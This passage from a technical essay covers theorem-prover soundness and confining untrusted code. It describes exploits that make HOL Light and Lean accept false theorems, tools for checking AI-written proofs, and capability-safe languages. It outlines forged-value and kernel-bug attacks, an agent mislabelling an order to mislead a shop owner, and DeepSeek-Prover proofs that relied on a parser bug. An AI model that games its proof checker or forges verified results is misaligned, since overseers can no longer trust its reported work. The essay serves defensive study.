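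Larger kernels leave more room for such mistakes. Adams counts about 900 lines in HOL Light's logical core, including supporting code, against about 13,000 in Coq, whose logic is much more complex. Users of Coq 8.4 found several contradictions, one of them involving types with more than 255 cases. In Isabelle, Ondřej Kunčar found a contradiction in a feature that its developers had already changed to remove an earlier contradiction. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* describes a kernel bug that led Lean, a newer prover, to accept a false refutation of the Collatz conjecture.

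### Holes in the host language

HOL Light's proof scripts are OCaml programs, and OCaml at the time let programs change the characters of a string in place. Adams showed how to use this to prove a falsehood in five lines.

The kernel has a theorem ⊢ T, where T is the constant "true", and it stores the constant's name as a string. An outside program can request that name, and it receives the kernel's own string instead of a copy. The program overwrites the letter T with F, so the theorem now reads ⊢ F, "false". Restoring the string at this point would also restore the theorem, so the program first uses a legitimate rule to prove ⊢ F = F about a freshly typed F. It then uses another legitimate rule to derive the right-hand side of that equation from the altered theorem. The result is a second theorem, ⊢ F, in which the constant's name is a different string. The program then changes the first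 string back. The original theorem looks untouched, the false one remains, and nothing unusual appears in the system's records.

This is the same kind of leak as the refund that contained its caller's memory cell, and Morris's rule about local cells would have forbidden it. HOL Zero is also written in OCaml, and Adams protected it against this trick.

A script can also use OCaml's unchecked cast, `Obj.magic`, to turn any invented statement into a theorem without calling the kernel. Even without the cast, a user can load a second, fake kernel that defines a new type also called `thm` and has a rule that accepts anything. The real `thm` remains abstract, but later scripts use the fake one. Adams regards this as practically unavoidable in a prover that users can extend, unless the language can stop them from replacing key components.

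To show what was at stake, Adams printed a real Flyspeck script that had been secretly altered. Its lemma about the sine of an angle has a fourth power where the true formula has a square, yet HOL Light accepts it, and readers had to find out how.

Other provers restrict their users' language more. Isabelle uses Standard ML, which has neither mutable strings nor unchecked casts. Coq is written in OCaml, but its users normally write proofs in a separate language, Ltac, which can't use OCaml's dangerous features unless someone has added an OCaml command that does.

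Some systems deliberately accept theorems that their kernel has not derived. Isabelle can take theorems from trusted outside programs, such as model checkers, which it calls oracles. Paulson calls oracles a break with LCF. Isabelle records which theorems depend on them, so users can see which results require the extra trust.

### Theorems that read as something else

People read a theorem on a screen, after another piece of code, the pretty printer, has turned it into text. HOL Light writes `?x` for "there is an x" and `!y` for "for every y". Adams got it to display

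```
|- ?x. !y. y = x
```

which appears to mean that some number equals every number. The kernel had proved nothing of the sort. Adams had created a variable whose name was the text `!y. y`, and the theorem means only that some x equals that variable. The theorem is true and the kernel made no mistake.

HOL Light also leaves types out when it displays theorems. For example, the theorem that any two values of a one-value type are equal looks on screen as if it held for every type.

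Freek Wiedijk called a system Pollack-consistent if it can correctly parse the formulas it prints (quoted by Kubota in a mailing-list message). HOL Light fails this test because it would parse the line above as a claim about every number. A system can pass and still display formulas incorrectly, for example if its printer swaps "true" and "false" and its parser swaps them back.

The shop has the same weakness. Its `make` accepts any text as an order number, so an agent could create a valid refund for an order called "A1047, already approved by the manager". If the owner's screen shows that text without quotation marks, the owner may believe it.

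### Accidents and attacks

Few of these faults seem to have harmed real work. In the same mailing-list discussion, Paulson wrote that he had never seen work spoilt by a soundness bug in a prover, but had seen much spoilt by unrealistic models, incorrect axioms or proofs of irrelevant properties. Adams agreed that those problems mattered more, but argued that the good record came from a small community of universities and specialist companies. He argued that if firms began to outsource proofs, some contractors would be tempted to exploit the faults.

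In his later paper, Adams therefore advises auditors to assume malicious intent, and not to argue that nobody would hit an obscure flaw by accident. He adds that even code written without malice can hit one, since an automatic procedure may generate variable names that no person would type. Adams's assumption is the more relevant one for an agent that an attacker may have hijacked, and decades of use by honest mathematicians are little evidence of how well the method withstands deliberate attack.

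Adams offered $100 to anyone who found a new soundness-related flaw in HOL Zero. The reward gives people a reason to attack the prover, which ordinary use does not. He also published a list of the flaws found, including those he found himself, and wanted other developers to publish such lists.

Another defence is to record a proof and replay it in a different prover. A fake kernel in the first system then does no harm, because the second system checks the steps again. But if both systems have the same display fault, a misleading theorem can pass through both unnoticed.

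### Proving the prover correct

Harrison tried to remove doubts about HOL Light's kernel by using HOL Light itself to prove the kernel correct. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so he proved two related results. In ordinary HOL, he proved the consistency of a weaker HOL that lacks the axiom of infinity, which provides an infinite type. In HOL with an extra axiom that supplies a larger universe of sets, he proved the consistency of ordinary HOL. The first result is still informative, because a bug in renaming variables would normally produce a contradiction with or without the axiom of infinity.

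A bug in HOL Light could have produced the proof of its own correctness. Harrison thought it unlikely that a bug nobody had met elsewhere would affect this proof. HOL Light can also export its proofs to Isabelle, which has a different internal design and probably different bugs.

The verification covered only a hand-written model of the OCaml code, which had to represent errors differently and omitted some shortcuts for saving memory. The verification also left out the rules of definition, where Saaltink and Jones had found their fault, and couldn't rule out attacks through OCaml. Adams remarked that it addressed only the first of his three groups, and that he could still prove false in about five lines.

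In *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, Kumar, Arthan and colleagues closed the gap over definitions by proving the inference rules sound, including the rules for defining new constants and types. They also produced a kernel in CakeML, a version of ML with a precise mathematical description of what each program does, and proved that each kernel function gives valid results for valid inputs. They had not yet proved that a module around the kernel would stop other code from making a `thm`.

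*A Verified Theorem Prover for Higher-Order Logic* (Abrahamsson, 2022) proves the soundness of Candle, a prover modelled on HOL Light and written in CakeML. It shows that only kernel functions can produce the values on which soundness depends, and derives the soundness of the entire prover from that of the kernel. Earlier arguments for LCF-style provers relied on ML's type system to stop other code from producing these values. Abrahamsson's proof instead uses a description of CakeML that ignores types, together with a few conditions on programs that Candle's construction guarantees. CakeML's compiler is also proved to generate machine code that behaves like the source program, so the final theorem covers the program that actually runs. It states that anything Candle presents as a theorem is true according to a formal semantics of higher-order logic.

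The theorem still assumes that the mathematical model of the computer matches the real hardware. Kumar and colleagues also explicitly assume that a suitable universe of sets exists and contains an infinite set, because HOL can't prove it. If a user adds contradictory axioms, the rules remain sound but the theorems become worthless. Users still have to check that a formal statement means what they intended, and most of the damage Paulson had seen came from statements that didn't. The proof about Candle was done in HOL4, a prover that has no such proof of its own and relies on an abstract type of theorems in the LCF style.

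## Did it hold when AI systems began to write the proofs?

In 2026, AI systems began to write formal proofs much larger than any that people had written by hand. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 work-years for 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for which its AI had written 13 million lines in 11 days. That proof is in Lean, the prover most popular with mathematicians, which makes Lean the largest test so far of whether a fixed, checked interface can contain an untrusted author. Lean's checks allowed mathematicians to accept a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day, but in the same year people, often with the help of AI, found several ways to make Lean accept a false statement.

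### A check in place of a hidden type

LCF protected its theorems with an abstract type, `thm`, but Lean doesn't use an abstract type for this. In Lean a statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is a value of that type. For example, a proof of "if it is raining, the pitch is wet" is a function that turns any proof that it is raining into a proof that the pitch is wet. If `f` is this function, `g` is a proof of "if the pitch is wet, the match is off", and `a` is a proof that it is raining, then `g (f a)` is a proof that the match is off. Lean stores this expression, called the proof term, as ordinary data.

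Anyone can write down a proof term, including nonsense such as `f (g a)`. To get a theorem accepted, a program sends the kernel a declaration containing a name, a statement and a proof term. The kernel works out the term's type. If the type matches the statement, the kernel adds the declaration to the environment, its record of accepted declarations. It rejects `f (g a)` because `g` takes a proof that the pitch is wet, and `a` proves only that it is raining. The shop could likewise let the agent write any pair of order number and amount, and have `submit` check each pair before paying.

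Sceptics can check these stored proofs with their own programs, such as nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. But Lean's tactics are Lean programs that run while Lean builds a file, and they share memory with the kernel. A hostile tactic can tamper with that memory or with other files on the computer.

The official guide, the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, therefore distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which may try to trick the user. It counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. The guide describes four checks, in order of strictness:

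- A tick in the editor means that the kernel has accepted the theorem.
- A command lists the axioms behind a theorem. Three are standard. The placeholder `sorry`, which stands for a missing proof, also appears in this list.
- A tool called lean4checker reads the compiled files and sends every declaration through the kernel again. This catches tactics that put a theorem into the environment without a check.
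- Comparator is for authors who may be attacking the system.

Reservoir's *Comparator* explains how this last tool works. The person who wants a proof writes the statement in a trusted file called the challenge and leaves the proof blank. Comparator builds the challenge and the submitted solution in a sandbox, which restricts what the code can do to the rest of the computer. It exports both as text and checks that the solution proves the same statement, with the same definitions and only the permitted axioms. It then checks the exported proof with Lean's kernel and, if the user wishes, with a second kernel, nanoda. The user still has to trust the sandbox, the operating system and at least one of the kernels.

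### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the distribution of the prime numbers. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge posted a four-page note but no paper. The proof existed only as 17 million lines of Lean code.

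The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics. They confirmed that the formal statement was correct, that the code compiled and proved exactly that statement, and that several checkers accepted the proof. They ran these checkers on an exported copy, which malicious code in the original files could not reach.

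*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) recorded the results as they came in. By the evening of the release, all 175,187 files had compiled without errors, and the five main theorems depended only on the three standard axioms. Nanoda accepted the full export after 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Con-leche, a new checker, took just over three minutes on 64. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, an agent from the company whose model had found the proof. Dozens of other people also compiled the code and got the same exported file; otherwise, the use of that company's agent would be a weakness.

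People still had to read the statement. In Mathlib it is a single line, which states that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. This line expresses the Riemann hypothesis only if the library defines the zeta function correctly. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that formalised this theory, including the statement of the hypothesis, more than a year before the proof. Experts had since vetted the statement, so nobody had to trust a definition written by the AI. The exported proof is about 62 gigabytes, while the five statements, exported with the parts of Mathlib they need, are about a third of a gigabyte.

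Alpöge wanted a correct proof, so the case is weak evidence about an author who wants to cheat. Better evidence comes from people who attacked Lean on purpose.

### A number that no constructor could make

*SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, 2026), posted in January 2026, gives a false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that is only a few lines long. Lean's natural numbers start at zero, but Hanson used an unchecked cast to disguise a negative number as a natural number, and sent the kernel a declaration that contained it. The kernel's fast built-in arithmetic gave contradictory answers when it compared this value with another number, and anything can be proved from a contradiction. Hanson called the proof valid only in the sense that a glitch allowed it. Lean's list of the axioms used in the proof showed nothing unusual.

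The proof passed both lean4checker and SafeVerify. SafeVerify is an unofficial tool that compares a submission with a reference statement, as Comparator does, but it reads Lean's compiled files, which can store the malformed number exactly as it was in memory. Comparator's export wrote the number as the text 4294967296. When Comparator read the text back, it got an ordinary natural number, so the proof no longer worked and Comparator rejected it. SafeVerify's developer posted a fix less than six hours after Hanson's message.

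Henrik Böving, who works on Comparator, replied that the kernel assumes that "everything is built from constructors". So the kernel's check depends on something like an abstract type, the type of well-formed expressions, and Hanson's cast had forged a value of that type. Exporting to text restores the guarantee, because the program that reads the text has to rebuild every expression with the permitted constructors, and it can't rebuild a value that no sequence of constructors produces.

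Böving expected that a skilled attacker could do much more with a crafted compiled file, for instance by making it point to the wrong part of memory. He described everyday Lean as a fast path that assumes a well-meaning user, and suspected that Rocq (formerly Coq) has the same weakness.

### Bugs in the kernel

Exporting to text doesn't help if the kernel accepts a well-formed but invalid proof. Between 22 July and 21 August 2026, the Lean team published four releases that fixed faults of this general kind, known as soundness bugs.

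Patrick Hulin found the first flaw with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)*, an attacker could use it only by running hostile code in the same process as the kernel, where cruder ways to cheat already existed. Comparator was not vulnerable to it.

The next bug, 14576, was worse. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by skybrian, quotes at length from a post-mortem by Leo de Moura, who created Lean. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar, one of the researchers behind the verified prover Candle, published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "false" and reported the bug. The Lean team posted a fix an hour later.

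The fault was in Lean's treatment of nested inductive types. A user defines an inductive type by listing the ways to build its values. For example, a list of numbers is either empty or a number followed by another list. The definition is nested if the new type appears inside an existing one, as when each node of a tree holds a list of smaller trees. To check such a definition, the kernel translates it into a simpler auxiliary type. The translation dropped any parameter that a type's contents did not mention, so the kernel never checked what the user had put there, and an attacker could use it to hide an expression that broke the type rules.

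The part of Lean that reads ordinary source code did check the parameter, so an attacker could reach the bug only by sending the definition directly to the kernel. As in the early HOL, where Saaltink and Jones found their contradiction, the flaw was in a rule for adding new definitions rather than in the ordinary steps of proof.

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* warns that the false proof survives the export, so Comparator offered no protection. Nanoda checked the hidden parameter, and an up-to-date copy would have rejected Kumar's proof, but a week-old copy accepted it because of an unrelated bug, which Jeremy Chen had reported and nanoda's developers had fixed a week before the report on Lean. Kumar's proof put an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted in the place that Lean's kernel failed to inspect. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence but couldn't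 rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

The Lean team then looked for similar faults. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* lists twelve changes to the kernel and related code. Five of them fix definite soundness faults, including the two from July. Two of these five faults affected people who used Comparator without an external checker.

### Several kernels at once

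The usual defence against such bugs is to check each important proof with several kernels written by different programmers, so that an attacker needs a single false proof that all of them accept. Kumar's example only partly supports this. It needed two separate bugs, which are harder to find than one, but someone working with an AI model found and combined them.

A stronger objection came three weeks later. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* describes a false proof that both Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted. When checking whether an expression is a proposition, Lean's kernel simplifies the expression's type. If the simplification got stuck, the kernel treated the expression as not being a proposition, when it should have rejected it. An attacker could use this error to skip a safety check and derive "false". The Lean team believed that lean4lean, another checker, did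 not have this bug, but lean4lean did share bug 14576 because its code for inductive types is a port of Lean's. Separate kernels evidently don't fail independently, so multiplying their individual chances of failure is not a valid way to estimate the chance that they fail together.

The same release fixed another kernel bug that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found with the company's internal models. An OpenAI agent then wrote two different false proofs that exploited the bug, and Nanoda caught both.

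Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that Lean's approach had worked well for years, with very few such bugs, until AI models became good at finding them. A public collection, the Lean Kernel Arena, now includes 36 checkers, but Breitner regards a checker with its own correctness proof as the real fix. In his first attempt at one, he placed a small LCF-style system for set theory inside a copy of nanoda, and this system had to justify each step the checker took. It could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib but was too slow for practical use, so he abandoned it.

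He then wrote con-leche, the checker that verified the Riemann proof in three minutes. It comes with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem, assuming set theory. The proof also answers the worry that Lean's logic might contain a contradiction. But con-leche is a Lean program, so its users still rely on Lean's compiler and runtime, whereas Candle's proof extends to the machine code.

### Faults below the kernel

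The release of 21 August also fixed a fault in Lean's runtime, which manages memory for every compiled Lean program, including the kernel. Lean keeps a 32-bit count of the references to each object, and an attacker could make the count overflow on a computer with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. The runtime would then release memory still in use, and the attacker could use this to prove "false". Nanoda was immune because it doesn't use Lean's runtime.

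Another overflow turned up in April 2026, in the Lean runtime used by a program that AI agents had proved correct. Ten agents had written a Lean version of zlib, a widely used compression library, and a proof that decompressing compressed data gives back the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a Claude agent attacked the library. The agent was given the code without the proofs, to hide that it had been verified. In 105 million test runs on unusual inputs, it found no memory errors in the library's own code, but it found one in Lean's runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n, and for the largest possible n this sum wrapped round to 23. The program then tried to read an enormous amount of data into that tiny space. The interval module's `sum` failed in the same way. The agent also crashed the library's archive reader, which nobody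 had verified.

In September, the security company Trail of Bits published another false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* traces it to a function that cuts a piece out of a text. Given an extremely large starting position, the function should return an empty text according to its logical definition, but the compiled version returned the whole text. Lean's `native_decide` command lets a proof rely on the result of compiled code, so the company's researchers could use both versions to prove that an empty text was equal to a non-empty one. They had found the mismatch while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. The kernel was not at fault, and the list of axioms included an extra entry for the compiled result, which a user who followed the official guide would have noticed.

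### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

All these attacks were deliberate. In *ProofGate*, Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu audited the published proofs of three AI provers to see what such systems normally produce. They listed the axioms each proof relied on, searched for banned proof commands, looked for counterexamples to each statement, and scored how closely each formal statement matched the original natural-language problem.

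The audit covered 635 proofs, 438 from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and 197 from Kimina-Prover. None had a gap or an unexplained axiom. All 438 DeepSeek proofs and 186 of the Kimina proofs also passed a stricter rule that excludes proofs relying on trust in Lean's compiler. The other 11 used `native_decide`. The third system, Goedel-Prover-V2, had published only the benchmark's problem statements, with `sorry` in place of each proof.

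The statements were less reliable than the proofs. In one set of DeepSeek's problems, 15.2 per cent of the formal statements did not match the problem as stated in words. This figure is a language model's estimate, but it is within 1.2 percentage points of the rate human experts found in another study. The benchmark supplied these statements, so the prover had solved the problems it was given.

A mismatch can be very small. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but doesn't exclude zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false, and no proof of it will compile. Other slips make a theorem easier to prove than it should be, and then the proof does compile.

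An author can also change what a statement means. In *A better Lean checker*, Rute (2025) used one line to redefine the plus sign as multiplication, then proved "1 + 0 = 0". The theorem is true under the new definition and passes every check on the official list except Comparator, which compares the definitions with those in the trusted file. Adams similarly fooled readers of HOL Light with a variable whose name looked like part of a formula.

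Comparator needs a trusted statement to compare with, and for some theorems nobody has one. One is the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, whose human proof runs to thousands of pages. The company Axiom has published a machine-checked version. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, many of them in a library written by AI, and Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem from them.

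Some of the proofs cover less than the main claim. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, and by Xena's count, 290 of the theorems in them came with Lean code. For about 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper claims to settle an algebra question that has been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only one of the paper's corollaries, so Lean has not confirmed the main result. *ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026) examines a public campaign to find a faster way to multiply whole numbers. Five of the campaign's ten goals were labelled "Proved", but only three of those proofs established the full claim, while the other two dealt with special cases. Mickus and Petkevičius also gave one of the open goals to a DeepSeek model, which produced 21 valid theorems but made no progress on the goal.

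Comparator can't detect cheating when the challenge leaves a definition for the solver to fill in. In Reservoir's example, the solver must supply a statement X and prove that the Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when X is true. The person who set the challenge wants X to be "true" or "false", but a solver can choose the Riemann hypothesis as X and prove the equivalence in one step. The kernel correctly accepts this proof because the challenge permitted any X.

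### A bet on whether anyone would notice

In 2026, two specialists in formal verification published a $256 bet on whether a flawed AI proof would fool experts within a year. To count, the proof has to claim a significant result and pass Comparator. At least two experienced Lean programmers have to spend time examining it, and the flaw has to remain undiscovered for at least 48 hours. The flaw may be a subtly wrong statement or an exploit of Lean itself. Kumar's Collatz proof wouldn't have met these terms, since reviewers could quickly see the cheat.

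The reason to expect such a proof is that companies train models by rewarding them for proofs that Lean accepts, which tends to produce models that cheat. In the one precedent, Rute (2025) reported in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* that at least three of DeepSeek-Prover V2's proofs relied on a bug in the part of Lean that reads source code. The bug let a theorem go missing without reaching the kernel. Rute didn't suggest that the model had planned this. A system that tries millions of proofs will sometimes hit a bug by chance, and if the checker accepts the result, training teaches the model to repeat it. However, Breitner wrote in December 2026 that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked.

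The specialist who bet against such a proof also expects more bugs and more cheating, but thinks experts would find the flaw in time. Any proof that passes Comparator exists as an exported file that can't run code, so experts can safely examine it with as many tools as they like. A trick that fools one tool usually looks wrong in another. For example, if someone writes out the faulty definition from the Collatz proof as ordinary source code, Lean immediately reports an error. He conceded that he had given less thought to statements that are themselves wrong, where these tools would have no error to find.

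## Which language features let code get around an abstract type?

Hanson used an unchecked cast to give Lean's kernel a number that no constructor could make, and Adams used a mutable string to change a theorem after HOL Light had proved it. Both features belong to the host language and act directly on the representation behind a value, so neither Hanson nor Adams needed a flaw in the type rules. Most languages have several such features, because programmers want them for debugging, saving data or calling older code. Each lets outside code do at least one of the three things that Morris set out to prevent: forge a value (his "impersonation"), discover what is inside one, or alter one.

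### Casts, foreign code and reflection

The unchecked cast that forges a refund from a pair also lets outside code turn a refund back into a pair and read it. A module can't prevent this, so the only remedy is to keep the cast away from outside code. Java's ordinary casts are less dangerous because the program checks them at run time and raises an error if the value has a different type.

Foreign code is code in another language, usually C, that a program calls for speed or to reuse an old library. C code can read and write any memory in the running program, so it can forge values of an abstract type, discover how they are represented, and alter them. *Checking Type Safety of Foreign Function Calls* (Furr and Foster, 2004) describes a checker that follows types across the boundary between OCaml and C to help programmers catch mistakes. For code from an untrusted author, the usual rule is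 to forbid foreign calls. Liu (2026) announced a small language, Jo, whose compiler permits foreign calls only in trusted code.

Reflection lets a running program inspect its own objects, for example by listing an object's fields and reading one by name. Mettler, Wagner and Close (2010) illustrate the danger in *Joe-E* with a Java class for a log. The log keeps its text in a private field, and its only operation adds a line. But Java's reflection can switch off the protection on private fields, so any code that holds the log can fetch the text and delete entries. To rule this out, a reviewer would have to read the whole program, not just the log's class. Joe-E, a restricted version of Java, removes reflection's ability to switch off this protection.

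A module can also expose a mutable part of its representation by accident, as HOL Light did with its strings. Outside code can then alter the representation without any special language feature. To prevent this, the module can copy mutable data whenever it receives or returns it, or use only immutable data. Joe-E lets a programmer mark a class as immutable, then checks that every field is fixed once the object exists and has an immutable type.

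### Exceptions, errors and saved data

An exception, the signal that a program raises when something goes wrong, can carry a hidden value out of a module. In an example from Mettler and colleagues, Alice's code calls Bob's code, which holds a capability that Alice's code should never get. Bob's code passes the capability to Chuck's code, which fails and raises an exception with the capability inside. Bob's code doesn't catch the exception, so it reaches Alice's code, which takes the capability out. Nothing in Bob's code shows that this can happen. Joe-E requires all exceptions to be immutable, which prevents them from holding capabilities.

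A failed constructor can also produce a forged value. In ML, a value doesn't exist until its constructor returns it, but a Java object exists before its constructor has finished. Mettler and colleagues describe a class of odd numbers whose constructor throws an exception when given an even number. An attacker can extend the class with a finalizer, which is code that Java runs before it reclaims an object's memory. After the constructor fails, the finalizer stores a reference to the half-built object. The number inside is still zero, so the attacker now has an instance of the odd-number class that contains an even number. Joe-E prevents this attack by banning finalizers.

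Joe-E also stops code from continuing after a serious error, such as running out of memory. An error like that halfway through an operation may leave an object in a state that breaks its invariant. An attacker can cause the error deliberately by using up most of the memory before calling the operation, and then exploit the damaged object. Joe-E programs therefore can't catch such errors or use Java's `finally` blocks, which run even after one.

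Serialization turns a value into bytes so that a program can store or send it. OCaml's standard library serializes a value of an abstract type like any other. When it reads bytes back, it doesn't check that they match the type the program gives them. So outside code can discover an abstract type's representation by serializing a value, and forge a value by reading in bytes of its own.

Two extensions of OCaml address this. *Acute* (Sewell, Leifer and colleagues, 2004) lets separately built programs exchange values without breaking the type rules. *The Implementation of HashCaml* (Billings, Sewell and colleagues, 2006) gives abstract types a run-time label, which the receiving program can compare with the type it expects. The label catches mix-ups, but an attacker who can write the bytes can usually copy the label too. It is safer to rebuild each value through its constructors, as Comparator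 does when it reads an exported proof.

### Two equal sets that OCaml can tell apart

Some leaks only reveal information. OCaml's equality test, `=`, works on almost every type, including abstract ones, and compares representations. OCaml's standard library has an abstract type for sets, which it stores as trees. The following code builds the set {1, 2} twice, adding the numbers in a different order each time:

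```
module S = Set.Make (Int)

let a = S.add 2 (S.add 1 S.empty)
let b = S.add 1 (S.add 2 S.empty)

let same_set  = S.equal a b     (* true  *)
let same_tree = (a = b)         (* false *)
```

The set `a` starts as a tree with only 1 in it. The library then adds 2 to the right of 1, because 2 is larger. The set `b` starts with 2 at the top, and 1 goes to its left:

```
a:   1            b:     2
      \                 /
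       2               1
```

The library's own test, `S.equal`, compares the members and correctly reports that the sets are equal, but the generic test compares the trees and reports that they differ. If a program receives a set {1, 2} that is known to have been built by adding one number at a time, it can use the generic test to compare the set with `a` and find which number was added first, even though the set's signature has no operation that reveals this.

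Representation independence fails here. If the library stored sets as sorted lists, `a = b` would be true, so an outside program can tell the two implementations apart. The invariants still hold, and outside code can't build a malformed tree.

Reynolds's abstraction theorem shows that any useful generic equality test has this problem. Suppose a function `eq` accepts two values of any type and respects every relation R between two representations:

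```
R(x, x′) and R(y, y′)  implies  eq x y = eq x′ y′
```

Let R relate every pair of values. Then the condition on the left is always true, so `eq` must give the same answer for all inputs. A function that works on every type and respects abstraction therefore can't test equality.

Standard ML would reject `a = b`, because an opaque signature makes the equality test unavailable for sets, as it does for Paulson's queues. The module's author can allow the test by writing `eqtype t` in the signature instead of `type t`. This is reasonable when every value has exactly one representation, as the shop's refunds do.

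OCaml also has a generic function, `compare`, that determines which of two values is larger, which reveals more. If the shop's refund module were in OCaml, an agent holding a refund for order A1047 could make its own refunds for the same order and compare them with it. Each comparison would halve the range of possible amounts, so 13 comparisons would always be enough to find an amount between 1 and 5000 cents. The shop doesn't mind if its agent knows the amount of a refund, but this would be a problem if the hidden value were a password.

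Generic printing leaks in the same way when a language can turn any value into text. A module can prevent this by defining how its values print. In the agent system that Odersky and colleagues built, for example, a protected value prints as a row of asterisks.

### Why hiding values doesn't confine a program

Even a refund type with none of these leaks would not stop an agent from reading the database password in a file or running the payment tool that the shop's staff use.

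*Lambda Capabilities* (Leonard, 2023) explains the gap using ordinary functions. If a language has no backdoors, a function can't change a variable it can't reach. It can reach its arguments and any global variables, and in most languages the file system and the network are in effect global variables too. If a language bans both kinds of global variable, a function can affect only what its caller passes to it. A reader can then tell what a function might do by looking at the call. The blog post alone depends on dozens of OCaml packages, too many for Leonard to read every version of each.

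Leonard's main example is a web server that receives two arguments, the network and a directory of public files. An attacker might request a path that leads out of that directory to the server's secret key. An ordinary server may well send the key, because it has permission to read it for other purposes. In Leonard's version, the code that answers requests holds a capability only for the public directory, so it cannot open the key even if it fails to check the path.

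A caller can also wrap a capability in a function that restricts it. Leonard shows wrappers that log each use, accept only positive numbers, let the caller withdraw access later, or stop working after three uses. The shop could give its agent a wrapped version of `submit` that limits the number of refunds, which the refund type can't do.

### Capability-safe languages

A capability-safe language enforces these rules on all untrusted code. *A Security Kernel Based on the Lambda-Calculus* (Rees, 1996) describes one built as a version of Scheme, a small language in the Lisp family. The report begins with a problem that now arises with every program an agent writes. Bart gives Lisa a program that sorts numbers. Lisa wants to use it to sort a list of credit card numbers, but the program might secretly email them to Bart. She can run it in an environment where it can't send email, or have someone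 she trusts inspect it first. Rees notes that no inspection can identify every harmless program, so any test has to be approximate.

Rees's system, Scheme 48, supports both approaches. One operation takes a program and a list of objects and returns a procedure that can use only those objects and whatever its caller passes to it. The program can't send email unless the list or the caller provides a way to do so. For inspected programs, the system has abstract types that work at run time, much like Morris's seals. A compiler can mark a procedure as harmless, and other code can check the mark.

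Most versions of Lisp and Scheme keep a global table of names, but Scheme 48's virtual machine has no register for one. Its run-time system's modules never change a global variable. A program must even hold the keyboard as an object before it can read a key. Scheme 48 ran Cornell University's mobile robots with no other operating system, and also supported a secure system for several users on one workstation.

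Joe-E applies the same idea to Java. It removes the leaks already described and two sources of ambient authority. Global variables may hold only immutable data, and programs may use only the part of Java's library that has been vetted, a process called taming. In standard Java, any code can turn a file name into an object that reads, writes or deletes the file, so Joe-E hides that operation. It also hides the operation that returns a file's parent directory, because a program could call it repeatedly to reach the whole disk.

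A third operation opens a named file inside a given directory, which is what a capability system needs. But if the caller supplies no directory, Java treats the name as a path from the top of the disk. Joe-E replaces the operation with a wrapper that first checks that a directory was supplied.

Mettler and colleagues regard taming as a substantial weakness of their approach, because one wrong decision can undo the guarantee. A security review of an earlier capability language, E, found that its developers had allowed several unsafe operations by mistake. Joe-E also doesn't limit how much memory or processor time a program uses. The largest system they describe is a web server that runs applications whose owners don't trust one another. It has about 13,000 lines of Joe-E and 4,000 lines of unrestricted Java, which need the same careful review as any other Java code.

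Emily is a capability-safe subset of OCaml. Such a subset must exclude unchecked casts, mutable global variables and functions that open any file by name. Mettler and colleagues write that Emily follows principles similar to those of Joe-E, the Java subset. Marc Stiegler and Mark Miller described Emily in a 2006 report, *How Emily Tamed the Caml*, and Bull (2007) adapted it from Windows to Mac and Linux in *Emily 0.41*. Leonard calls Emily an old proof of concept and doesn't expect OCaml itself to become capability-safe soon.

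Haskell is stricter to begin with, because a function's type shows whether it can affect the outside world. A function from `Int` to `String` can only compute a string, while one that returns an `IO` action can describe reading files or sending messages. Full Haskell has ways around this restriction, which the Safe Haskell mode removes. It blocks imports of unchecked casts and of the function that hides an action inside an ordinary value. It also bans Template Haskell, which generates code during compilation and can access the hidden constructors of abstract types, and requires imported foreign functions to have an `IO` type. But an `IO` action can still open any file by name. To confine an agent, the programmer has to define a narrower type of action and accept only actions of that type.

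### Scala's safe mode

The programming language Scala 3 now has a restricted mode intended partly for code written by AI agents. It builds on capture checking, in which the compiler records in a value's type which capabilities the value can use. For example, a function that writes a string to the file `f` has the type `String ->{f} Unit`. A function of type `String -> Unit` has no capabilities, so it can't write to any file.

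Scala's *Safe Mode* page lists six restrictions. Most of them prevent code from hiding a capability from the compiler.

| Restriction | Leak it closes |
|---|---|
| No unchecked casts or pattern matches | Forging a value, or giving it a type that omits its capabilities |
| Nothing from the `caps.unsafe` module | Turning off capability tracking for a chosen variable |
| No `@unchecked` annotations | Telling the compiler to skip a check |
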